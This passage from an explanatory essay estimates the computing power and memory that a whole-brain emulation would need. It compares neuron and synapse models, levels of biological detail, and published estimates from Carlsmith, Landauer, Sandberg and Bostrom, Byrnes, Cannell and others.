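The estimate adds the computation for synapses to the computation for neurons, so changing an input makes little difference if it affects only the smaller part. For example, 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, need 10^14 FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per synaptic event. If each of 86 billion Izhikevich neurons needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, the neurons need 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The total, leaving out learning, is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The table shows how this total changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

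| Change | New total, FLOP/s | Compared with 1.2 × 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire 0.1 times a second | 1.1 × 10^15 | Slightly lower |
| Neurons fire 10 times a second | 2.1 × 10^15 | 1.7 times |
| 10^15 synapses | 2.1 × 10^15 | 1.7 times |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic event | 1.1 × 10^16 | 9 times |
| Update every synapse every millisecond | 1.0 × 10^17 | 80 times |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.0 × 10^17 | 85 times |
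| Update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.0 × 10^18 | 800 times |
| An artificial network for each neuron, at 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.4 million times |

The choice of neuron model affects this total most, followed by whether the program updates inactive synapses. More accurate synapse counts or firing rates would barely change it. They would matter more if each synaptic event required 100 FLOP, because synapses would then account for most of the computation, and a tenfold change in either the synapse count or the firing rate would change the total almost tenfold.

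Estimates that use time steps are therefore much higher than Carlsmith's, even when they describe similar networks. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation gives 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't seem to match the method they use elsewhere, which would give 10^19 FLOP/s (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP per update × 1,000 updates per second).

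### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing resources needed to run an emulation, rather than to match what a person can do. The simpler of their two scenarios uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly after each spike. In the more complex one, each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, which is probably enough to capture some processing in the dendrites, and synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after use.

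They count the operations in each model's equations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and a clock-driven simulation, which updates everything at each time step. They conclude that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster of processors, but that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, could do it. Colossus has a theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations a second, which implies that a clock-driven simulation would need around 10^20 FLOP/s or less.

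Synapses probably account for most of the computation. Updating 10^14 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds takes 10^18 FLOP/s for each FLOP in an update, so updates of 10 FLOP would take 10^19 FLOP/s. Integrate-and-fire neurons would add at most 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is negligible. Modeling each neuron instead as five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, each needing 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, would add about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 5% of the synapses' total.

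An event-driven program could avoid nearly all the synaptic computation. In the simpler scenario, the effects of different spikes add together, so a neuron can keep one running total for all synapses with the same time course. In the more complex scenario, a synapse recovers along a known curve, so the program can wait until the next spike arrives to calculate its strength. At one spike a second and 10 FLOP per event, the synapses would require 10^15 FLOP/s in either scenario.

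| Rough FLOP/s for a human brain | Clock-driven synapses | Event-driven synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, simple synapses | 10^19 | 1 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, short-term plasticity | 10^19 | 5 × 10^17 |

In the simpler scenario the total falls by a factor of several thousand, but in the more complex one it falls only about twentyfold, because the program still has to update the Hodgkin–Huxley compartments at every step. These figures are rough, and 10 FLOP per update is a guess. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have studied the computing requirements of synapse models much less than those of neuron models, even though synapses often account for most of the computation.

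Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, non-neuronal cells or chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the more complex scenario isn't an upper limit, since a highly detailed model might use hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments each, the neurons alone would need about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

### Brains don't perform FLOPs

A common objection to this approach is that a brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. It has no central clock, its signals are partly analogue and noisy, and the same parts store and process memories. Asking how many FLOP/s it performs may therefore seem like a category mistake.

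Carlsmith replies that his estimates assume only that a computer could do the same tasks as the brain if it performed enough FLOPs, not that the brain itself performs anything like a FLOP. Similarly, it makes sense to ask how much floating-point arithmetic a weather model needs to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane does no arithmetic.

This answers the objection, but an amount of computing power that is enough to simulate the brain isn't a measurement of the brain itself, and less might be enough. Carlsmith notes that applying the mechanistic method to an ordinary computer chip could overestimate the chip's capacity. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every transistor takes far more arithmetic than the chip itself performs, and the same could be true of simulating neurons.

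The reply assumes that conventional computers can, at least in principle, do everything the brain does. Carlsmith makes this assumption without defending it. He says it is widely shared among scientists, though some dispute it, including the physicist Roger Penrose. If Penrose is right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough for some of the brain's tasks. For people who accept the assumption, the brain's lack of a clock or digital signals matters only if it makes the brain's work harder to reproduce on a computer.

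## How much memory a simulated brain must keep at hand

The worked chip budget needed 5,000 chips just to store the synapses, assuming four bytes per synapse. Published estimates of the brain's memory vary far more than that assumption could. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes figures from about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to 10^20 bits (12 million terabytes). The highest comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime and so measured the signals passing through a brain rather than the information it retains. Most of the remaining spread comes from confusing what a person has learned, what the synapses can store, and what a computer must hold while simulating the brain.

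### What a person has learned

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used people's performance in memory experiments to estimate how much they learn, without assuming anything about neurons. As Merkle explains, he treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, so he could work out its capacity from what went in and what came out.

People in these experiments read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they answered questions, often true-or-false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory could affect the score. Often a second group answered the same questions without having studied the material, because people can guess some of the answers. The difference between the groups' scores gave the amount remembered, which Landauer divided by the time spent studying.

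Information theory can be used to convert scores to bits. Someone who gets every true-or-false question right has one bit of information about each answer, while someone who gets 75% right, when guessing would give 50%, has only about 0.19 bits.

The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that adds up to about 3 × 10^9 bits, or 370 megabytes, if nothing is forgotten. Landauer also allowed for forgetting and tried other methods, and his estimates were around 10^9 bits. By his figures, recognising a picture takes 10 to 14 bits and knowing a word takes 30 to 50, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words would fit in about 250 kilobytes.

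Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also leaves out learning to see, walk and understand speech, and the rate of two bits a second may not apply to toddlers. But the synapses could store several hundred thousand times as much as the estimate. Landauer speculated that this surplus capacity lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

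### What the synapses could store

A synapse that could only be strong or weak would store one bit. With 26 distinguishable strengths, it would store log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues arrived at 26 by measuring how precisely the brain sets the size of its synapses (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015).

The study examined synapses on spines, the small knobs that stick out from dendrites. The volume of a spine's head is a good proxy for the strength of its synapse, because synapses on larger heads tend to have more receptors and are more likely to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. The main sample was a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, reconstructed completely from electron microscope images. It contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay entirely inside it.

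Sometimes an axon makes two synapses onto the same dendrite. Both synapses have the same history of spikes from the axon and activity in the receiving cell. If that history sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is. The team used ten such pairs from the block and seven from two other rats. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3% of the pair's average spine volume, compared with 39% for synapses that shared an axon but were on different dendrites. Small spines matched as closely as large ones.

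The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count the distinct sizes in that range, the team spaced them so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in perception research. With a spread of 8.3%, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

Number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26

A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. The small sample is a bigger concern. The team calculates that random pairs would match this closely only once in 5,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but synapses in other regions may be less precise. The same group later measured the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and found about 2.7 bits per synapse, or about 3.7 bits half an hour after stimulation that strengthens synapses.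 It also reanalysed the original region with a method that accounts for how often each size occurs, and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Errors in measuring the spines would make pairs look less alike than they are, so the true precision could be higher.

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could store 59 terabytes, compared with 34 terabytes at 2.7 bits each. The number of synapses matters more, since 10^15 of them could store 590 terabytes at 4.7 bits each.

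These figures are upper limits on the information stored in synapse strengths. Many synapses may hold the same information as others, and some may owe their strength to genes rather than experience. The figures leave out the information a synapse can carry in which neurons it connects. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives a simple upper limit for this, the logarithm of the number of targets the synapse could have grown towards. With 1,000 possible targets, that's about 10 bits, twice as much as the strength holds. Only an observer who could inspect every synapse would be sure of recovering all of this information. A brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes, and may recover much less.

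### The cost of the wiring

In a simulation, the wiring usually takes up more memory than the strengths. To deliver a spike, a program has to know where each of the sending neuron's synapses leads. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits. For 10^14 synapses, the target numbers come to about 460 terabytes, nearly eight times as much as the strengths. The two together take about 520 terabytes, already more than the 400 in the chip budget. (The program needn't store the sender's number with each synapse if it groups the synapses by sender.)

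A full anatomical map would be larger. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) identifies each synapse by four numbers: the sending neuron, the ending on its axon, the receiving neuron, and the point of contact on its dendrite. More detailed versions add the coordinates and radius of each contact. A simulation of point neurons can discard most of this. A simulation with five compartments per neuron needs three extra bits per synapse to record which compartment receives the signal. The microscope images used to make such a map are larger still. Zanichelli and colleagues say they can reach exabytes (millions of terabytes) even for a small mammal, but they can stay on disk because the simulation doesn't use them.

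One of several ways to shorten the target numbers is to sort each neuron's targets and store only the gap between each number and the next. In the chip budget, each neuron has about 1,160 synapses. If their targets were scattered at random across the brain, sorting would reduce the theoretical minimum from about 36 bits per synapse to 28.

Local wiring further reduces the memory needed. If all of a neuron's targets were among the nearest million neurons, the gaps would take about 11 bits each, or 140 terabytes for the whole brain. Real neurons also have distant targets, which would need longer codes.

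A program can also number the neurons separately on each chip. With 86 billion neurons spread over 5,000 chips, each chip holds about 17 million and needs only 25 bits to identify each one. The 2019 chip with 32-bit synapses uses 8 bits, enough for 256 local neurons. But this works well only if the wiring is local. When a spike arrives, the chip has to look up the sender's synapses. If the wiring were random, each sender would have only about 1.1 synapses on each chip it reached, so the chip's table of senders would be nearly as long as its list of synapses.

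Regular wiring further reduces the memory needed. If a neuron's type and position narrowed each of its connections to 1,000 equally likely targets, recording the actual target would take 10 bits. A generic network doesn't need to store its connections if it can regenerate them from a formula, as Izhikevich's did. To emulate a particular person's brain, researchers would have to discover whatever wiring rules it follows and store every exception.

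Unpacking compressed wiring takes extra operations each time a neuron fires. In the event-driven budget, the chips used about 0.02% of their arithmetic capacity, so they would usually have plenty left for this.

### The cost of change

A strength stored at 4.7 bits can describe a synapse at one moment, but it's too coarse for learning. The 26 possible values are about 17% apart. If a learning rule strengthens a synapse by 1% and the program rounds the result to the nearest value, the change disappears. Even a hundred such changes in a row leave the synapse where it started. Storing the strength at 16 bits mostly avoids this. Alternatively, the program can round up or down at random, with odds chosen so that small changes are preserved on average.

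Many learning rules also require a record of recent activity. If a rule depends only on spike timing, the program can often keep one record per neuron, which takes little memory. But if a rule strengthens synapses that were active shortly before a reward, the program must be able to identify those synapses when the reward arrives, possibly seconds later. It therefore keeps a "trace" for each synapse, a number that rises with the relevant activity and then fades.

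Real synapses seem to keep records of this kind. Bartol and colleagues point out that a spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter. If one spike in ten succeeds, a synapse would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size as precisely as they observed, which would take 22 minutes at one spike a second. If half succeed, it would take about two and a half minutes. They suggest that an enzyme in the spine does the averaging, since it's known to add up calcium signals over minutes to hours. A model of this process would need at least one more stored number per synapse.

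The table shows what each item takes for 10^14 synapses and 86 billion neurons, without compression.

| What the program stores | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|
| Strength at 4.7 bits | 59 |
| Strength at 16 bits, replacing the line above | 200 |
| Target neuron, 37 bits | 460 |
| Delay, 4 bits | 50 |
| Short-term plasticity, two 16-bit numbers per synapse | 400 |
| Learning trace, one 16-bit number per synapse | 200 |
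| Neuron state, 100 bytes per neuron | 9 |
| Input totals for 16 future time steps, 4 bytes each | 6 |

With 16-bit strengths, everything together takes about 1,300 terabytes, or 1.3 petabytes. The neurons' own state accounts for less than 1% of that.

The same calculation gives a rough memory figure for each of the two scenarios from Zanichelli and colleagues. The simpler scenario, with integrate-and-fire neurons, stores a strength, target and delay for each synapse. These take 57 bits, rounded up to 8 bytes, for a total of about 800 terabytes. The more complex scenario, with five-compartment neurons, also stores short-term plasticity and a compartment number, which raises the memory per synapse to 12 bytes and the total to about 1,200 terabytes. Neither scenario includes long-term learning.

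The simpler scenario would need about 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the complex one about 15,000. The complex scenario needs only 50% more memory, although its event-driven version takes over a hundred times as much arithmetic as the simpler scenario. El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes of memory, could hold either scenario at 10^14 synapses but neither at 10^15. Modelling the chemistry inside synapses would take even more memory, which is one reason Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 storage estimates cover such a wide range.

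### Stored knowledge or an efficient circuit

A petabyte is roughly ten million times what Landauer thought a person remembers. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that a machine with human abilities would not need most of that extra memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with von Neumann's abilities at human speed. This assumes that somebody has worked out how to build such an AI and that programmers have had a few years to make it efficient.

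His memory estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and the like as any person has. A person would then have about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. If that fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Storing that much would mean retaining 100 bits a second for 25 years, which is 50 times Landauer's rate.

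The weak point is the comparison with GPT-3. One commenter objected that the comparison is circular because it depends on a language model of that period already storing everything that human-level language requires. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of those books compresses to around 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more.

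Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his overall view. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of working memory he assumed for the PC, or in the 24 gigabytes on its graphics card. A program might get around this by leaving most of its knowledge in slower storage until it is needed. Byrnes does think most human memories lie dormant at any given moment, since people often fail to make a connection until something reminds them.

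He still has to explain why the brain has 10^14 synapses if it stores so little. His main answer is that synapses calculate as well as store information. If a piece of knowledge is used in 1,000 different calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it. For example, the primary visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately in each small patch of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can learn one edge detector and use it everywhere.

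Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of the hardware AI needs, agrees that the brain's information content is probably much smaller than 10^14 bytes. But he thinks a program small enough for Byrnes's PC would need much more arithmetic, because circuits that run efficiently are never compact stores of information. His example is a neural network that encodes a three-dimensional scene. The network can be very small, but looking up a single point means calculating with all of its weights. A table of the same scene takes far more memory, but a program can find the point by reading a few entries. Cannell thinks GPT-3 computes much the same thing as the brain's language areas, but in the compact way rather than the brain's large, sparse way.

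He also questions whether the graphics card would be fast enough. The card reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s only when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Even without the zeros, the card would have to fetch about one byte for every operation, and 10^14 bytes a second is the bandwidth of 100 such cards. (Storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take thousands of them.)

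Byrnes replies that if the brain used extra memory to save arithmetic, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one pass forward through the network and one back, and that a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP. If both do a similar amount of thinking, GPT-3 is ten times more efficient. Cannell puts the GPT-3 figure at 8 × 10^11 and thinks the cortex might use only 3 × 10^11, which makes the two roughly equal given the uncertainty.

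Cannell's count for GPT-3 looks more accurate, because the forward pass alone takes one multiplication and one addition for each of 175 billion weights, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations. But nobody knows how much human thought a pass through GPT-3 corresponds to, so the comparison can't show which of them is right.

Cannell and Byrnes are closer to agreement on learning. Cannell argues that a larger network can learn more from each example, and that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth of GPT-3's training data. Byrnes now accepts that a learner benefits from spare capacity. He suggests that it keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. He guesses that this matters for fewer than 1% of synaptic events, and that the rest of the time a program could use a much smaller summary of the ideas best supported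 so far. If he's wrong, a machine that learns as it goes might need to keep the full set of ideas in fast memory all the time.

Both are discussing a machine that can do what a person does, and Landauer's estimate is relevant to the same goal. Such a machine can store one edge detector instead of thousands. A program that emulates a particular brain can't merge duplicates this way, because two synapses that carry the same information still act on different neurons and may later change in different ways. Merging them might preserve the person's knowledge, but the program would no longer reproduce the causes of that person's behaviour. An emulation therefore needs memory for all of its synapses while it runs, even if a saved copy on disk compresses very well.

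## How much biological detail has to be simulated

The estimates so far are for simulations that store a few numbers per synapse and model each neuron as a point or a handful of compartments. A real neuron has a branching tree of dendrites with chemical reactions throughout, and other cells around it also send signals. The hardware estimate depends more on how much of this detail a simulation can leave out than on the number of neurons or synapses.

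### Eleven levels of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from large functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). They adapted the list from one John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. From level 4 onwards, each level includes the detail of the previous one and adds finer detail. The table gives their figures for a human brain at the levels where they estimated both processing and storage.

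| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage, terabytes | Workshop favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | |
| 4 | Spikes and changing synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | Yes |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each compartment | 10^22 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | Yes |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | |
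| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but that the contributions of ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell and random synaptic failures probably require level 6 or finer. The study thanks 13 participants by name, and not all of them were neuroscientists, so the poll results are little more than informed guesses.

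Each FLOP/s figure is the number of things a model tracks, multiplied by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 6, for example, 10^16 compartments with 100 kinds of molecule each, at 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates a second, need 10^25 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", and the level 5 estimate varies widely with them. They assume 10,000 compartments per neuron, or roughly one per synapse. At 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, 10^11 such neurons would need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the figure in the table. With the five compartments per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues use, the same number of neurons would need only 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is also a level 5 model, but the table's figure for that level is about 17,000 times as large.

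(An appendix to the 2008 study lists 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 1.12 × 10^28 bits for a model with 10,000 compartments per neuron. Both look like slips. The first treats 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as if it were per second. The second should be 1.12 × 10^17 bits, because 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each take 14,000 terabytes.)

Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing required by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter. Adding chemistry at level 6 also multiplies the memory by 100. The supercomputer El Capitan has somewhat less memory than level 4 needs. Level 6 would require the memory of about 185 El Capitans and the processing power of almost six million.

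Whether any of these levels is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom, because events at the two scales are largely independent. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small-scale motion too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one scale below which detail stops mattering, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

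Noise in the brain is a good reason to expect that detail below some level doesn't need to be simulated. Synapses fail at random, and the brain works anyway. If leaving out a detail changes the outcome by less than this noise does, the model's activity is practically indistinguishable from activity the real brain might have produced. The argument is weaker for errors that always push in the same direction, because they can build up, especially in a brain that learns, while random errors tend to cancel. Small disturbances also sometimes have large effects. For example, experimenters have influenced an animal's response to a sensation by stimulating a single neuron.

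### How complicated one neuron is

One way to look for a cut-off is to find the simplest model that still reproduces what a neuron does. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried this with an existing, very detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron in the cortex. They fed it spikes on 1,278 input channels, recorded its voltage and the spikes it sent out, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond. Their temporal convolutional network needed about 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the spikes well.

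The highest figure in the earlier operation count, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, is based on this study. Giving every neuron its own network would also take 1.7 million terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the number reflected the type of network used more than the neuron itself. A convolutional network computes its output from a stretch of past input, whereas a neuron retains the effects of past input in its voltage and chemistry. Their model, the ELM neuron, has a set of memory values that fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network combines these values with the new input to update them. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs along each stretch of dendrite.

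All four models in the next table predict spikes with about the same accuracy. The FLOP/s figures are rough estimates that assume two operations per parameter per millisecond.

| Model of the same cell | Parameters | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
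| ELM | 53,000 | 1 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 2 × 10^7 | 1 × 10^18 |

The estimate for a whole brain therefore fell by a factor of more than a thousand in two years, even though knowledge about neurons had not changed. The original figure was never a good lower bound, because directly simulating a neuron made of 500 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments takes about 6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which is probably less than the convolutional network needed. Branch-ELM needs about as much arithmetic as 13 of these compartments.

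A point neuron would still have been too simple. When Spieler and colleagues removed parts of their model, they found that accurate predictions took 10 to 20 memory values, compared with one or two in common point models. Accuracy also dropped a good deal when they simplified how the model combines its inputs. Within a single branch, though, simple addition was nearly enough, and a version with 45 branches, 15 memory values and 5,329 parameters was still accurate enough. This evidence suggests that the right amount of detail for such a cell lies between a point neuron and a full reconstruction. At that level of detail, simulating a brain made entirely of such cells would take about 10^18 FLOP/s.

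That figure could be too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a few short dendrites. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex needed Branch-ELM's level of detail, they would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The figure could also be too low, because all these networks imitate a model of a rat's neuron, and human cortical neurons may be more complicated. Spieler and colleagues cite a 2020 study of electrical spikes in the dendrites of human cells as part of the evidence that single neurons do sophisticated processing. The model cell also had fewer inputs than the 10,000 or so synapses of an average human cortical neuron, and it did not learn.

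Spieler and colleagues also stress that the size of the model depends on what counts as a good enough fit and on what the model is for. In these tests, every prediction starts from the correct input. In a network, though, each neuron's errors become part of the next neuron's input, and testing a single cell can't show whether those errors fade or grow.

A machine that only has to match a person's abilities also doesn't need to match each neuron. Complex neurons may do work that a larger number of simple ones could do. A single ELM neuron with 150 memory values and about 100,000 parameters was given an image one pixel at a time and had to decide whether a path connected two dots. It scored 77%, where guessing gives 50%. That is impressive for one unit, but the unit was much larger than the one that matches the cortical cell, and its training method isn't biologically plausible. Spieler and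 colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from this result.

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) studies networks of ELM neurons rather than single cells. Researchers can give each neuron in these networks more memory values without changing the wiring, or add neurons without changing how complex each one is. According to the title, how much a network gains from connections that follow the layout of its sensory input depends on how complex its neurons are. If the same is true of brains, a simulation with accurate wiring but overly simple neurons may misrepresent what the wiring does.

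### Glia, chemicals, electrical junctions and proteins

Carlsmith adds nothing to his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), diffusing chemicals or direct electrical junctions, partly because he considers most of this signalling slow. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the importance of each as an open question. How much each would add to a simulation depends on its speed and on how many separate quantities the program would have to track.

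Glia respond to chemical signals with waves of calcium that spread from cell to cell, and they can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. These waves take seconds. If glia turn out to process information in fine detail, Sandberg and Bostrom expect storage to grow at least tenfold but processing to grow much less, because a program could update glia far less often than neurons.

That is right for a clock-driven simulation, but an event-driven one updates a typical synapse only about once a second, so a glial process that needs ten updates a second is no longer slow by comparison. Suppose there are 10^11 glial cells with 100 changing numbers each, and each number is updated ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update. The glia would need 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as all the synaptic events in the worked chip budget, but only 20 terabytes of memory at two bytes per number. If they instead had ten changing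 numbers for every synapse, they would need 10^17 FLOP/s and 2,000 terabytes.

Sandberg and Bostrom count over 200 neuromodulators (chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons). They think an emulation probably has to model all the interactions of these chemicals, since they affect mood, learning and perception. In one simulation they cite, cells up to 20 micrometres away can detect a single release of dopamine, and half of the dopamine is gone after 100 milliseconds. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads 100 to 200 micrometres.

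A program could track these chemicals by dividing the brain into small cubes and storing the concentration of each chemical in each cube. With cubes 10 micrometres wide, the brain has 1.4 × 10^12 of them. Storing 200 chemicals at two bytes per concentration takes 560 terabytes, and updating each concentration 100 times a second at 10 FLOP per update takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Cubes 100 micrometres wide, which might be fine enough for nitric oxide, would cut both figures by a factor of a thousand. Most chemicals are probably absent from most of the brain, which would lower both figures further. Finding out what the chemicals do is harder than tracking them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulators, and that most brain models leave neuromodulation out.

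Gap junctions, where current flows directly between two cells, are fast and never switch off. The number in the human brain is uncertain, but if each neuron had ten, there would be about 4 × 10^11, since two cells share each junction. Calculating the current through one takes about four operations, so simulating them all in 0.1-millisecond steps would take 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Storing 8 bytes for each would take only 3 terabytes. Gap junctions could also add a lot of traffic between chips, because a neuron would have to send its voltage to its partners 10,000 times a second instead of only when it spikes. But the connected cells have to touch, so a sensible layout would usually put them on the same chip.

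The molecular machinery of learning is the slowest of these and potentially the most demanding. Level 7 tracks about 1,000 proteins and small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments, and updating all of them 10,000 times a second takes 10^26 FLOP/s. That rate seems wasteful for proteins whose concentrations change over minutes or hours. One update a second would take only 10^22 FLOP/s, though some chemistry, such as the calcium that enters a synapse with each spike, is too fast for this. Updating less often wouldn't reduce the storage, which would still be 10 million terabytes, more than 1,800 times the memory of El Capitan.

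If there is a cut-off at the synapse, a few summary numbers could replace all this chemistry. Storing ten more two-byte numbers for each of 10^14 synapses would take 2,000 terabytes. If each update to a number took 10 FLOP, updating them all only when a spike arrived, at one spike a second, would need 10^16 FLOP/s, and updating them ten times a second would need 10^17 FLOP/s.

| What the simulation adds | How fast it acts | Extra FLOP/s | Extra memory, terabytes |
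|---|---|---|---|
| Glia | Seconds | 10^15 to 10^17 | 20 to 2,000 |
| Diffusing chemicals | Tenths of a second or slower | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.6 to 560 |
| Gap junctions, ten per neuron | Under a millisecond | 2 × 10^16 | 3 |
| Ten summary numbers per synapse | Seconds to hours | 10^16 to 10^17 | 2,000 |
| A thousand proteins and other molecules per compartment | Minutes to hours | 10^22 | 10 million |

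These figures are illustrations built on guesses. All the rows above the last one add up to less than 10^18 FLOP/s and about 4,600 terabytes. That is far more computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but the total is within reach of a large machine. The figures suggest that the requirements become extreme only if a brain's behaviour depends on individual kinds of protein in ways that no short summary can capture.

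### What worms, flies and fish can show

The most direct way to find out which details matter is to build models of small brains and compare them with the animals. Computing power hardly limits this work. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and simulating them at 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond takes less than 10^10 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say that one graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

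The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no dendrites, and takes its connections from a map of a real fly's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. This is evidence that coarse models can be enough, because such a model should have failed if every branch of every neuron mattered to every behaviour.

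However, feeding and grooming involve fairly direct routes from sensation to movement. A hungry fly responds to sugar more readily than a well-fed one, even though their wiring is much the same. A model with fixed connections and no neuromodulators predicts the same response for both, and it can't simulate how a fly learns.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) illustrates a more general reason for caution with an imaginary neuron. The neuron has two branches with three inputs each, and a branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are active at once. The chance of a spike is 6% with neither branch active, 46% with one and 86% with both. Someone who fits a model that just adds up the separate effects of the six inputs captures 55% of the information that the inputs carry about the output. With only a summary of each branch, they capture 81% of what those summaries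 carry, and with a single value for the whole cell, they capture 99%.

The simple model appears more accurate as the view gets coarser, partly because coarser views carry less information. A simple model can capture nearly all of that information and still miss much of what the neuron does. A simple fly model that predicts well is therefore a good description at the level tested, but it doesn't show that the fly's neurons are simple inside. Dehghani concludes that the right level of detail depends on what researchers measure and what they disturb. A point-neuron model might predict what happens when they silence a whole neuron, yet be useless for predicting the effect of a drug that blocks one type of channel in the dendrites.

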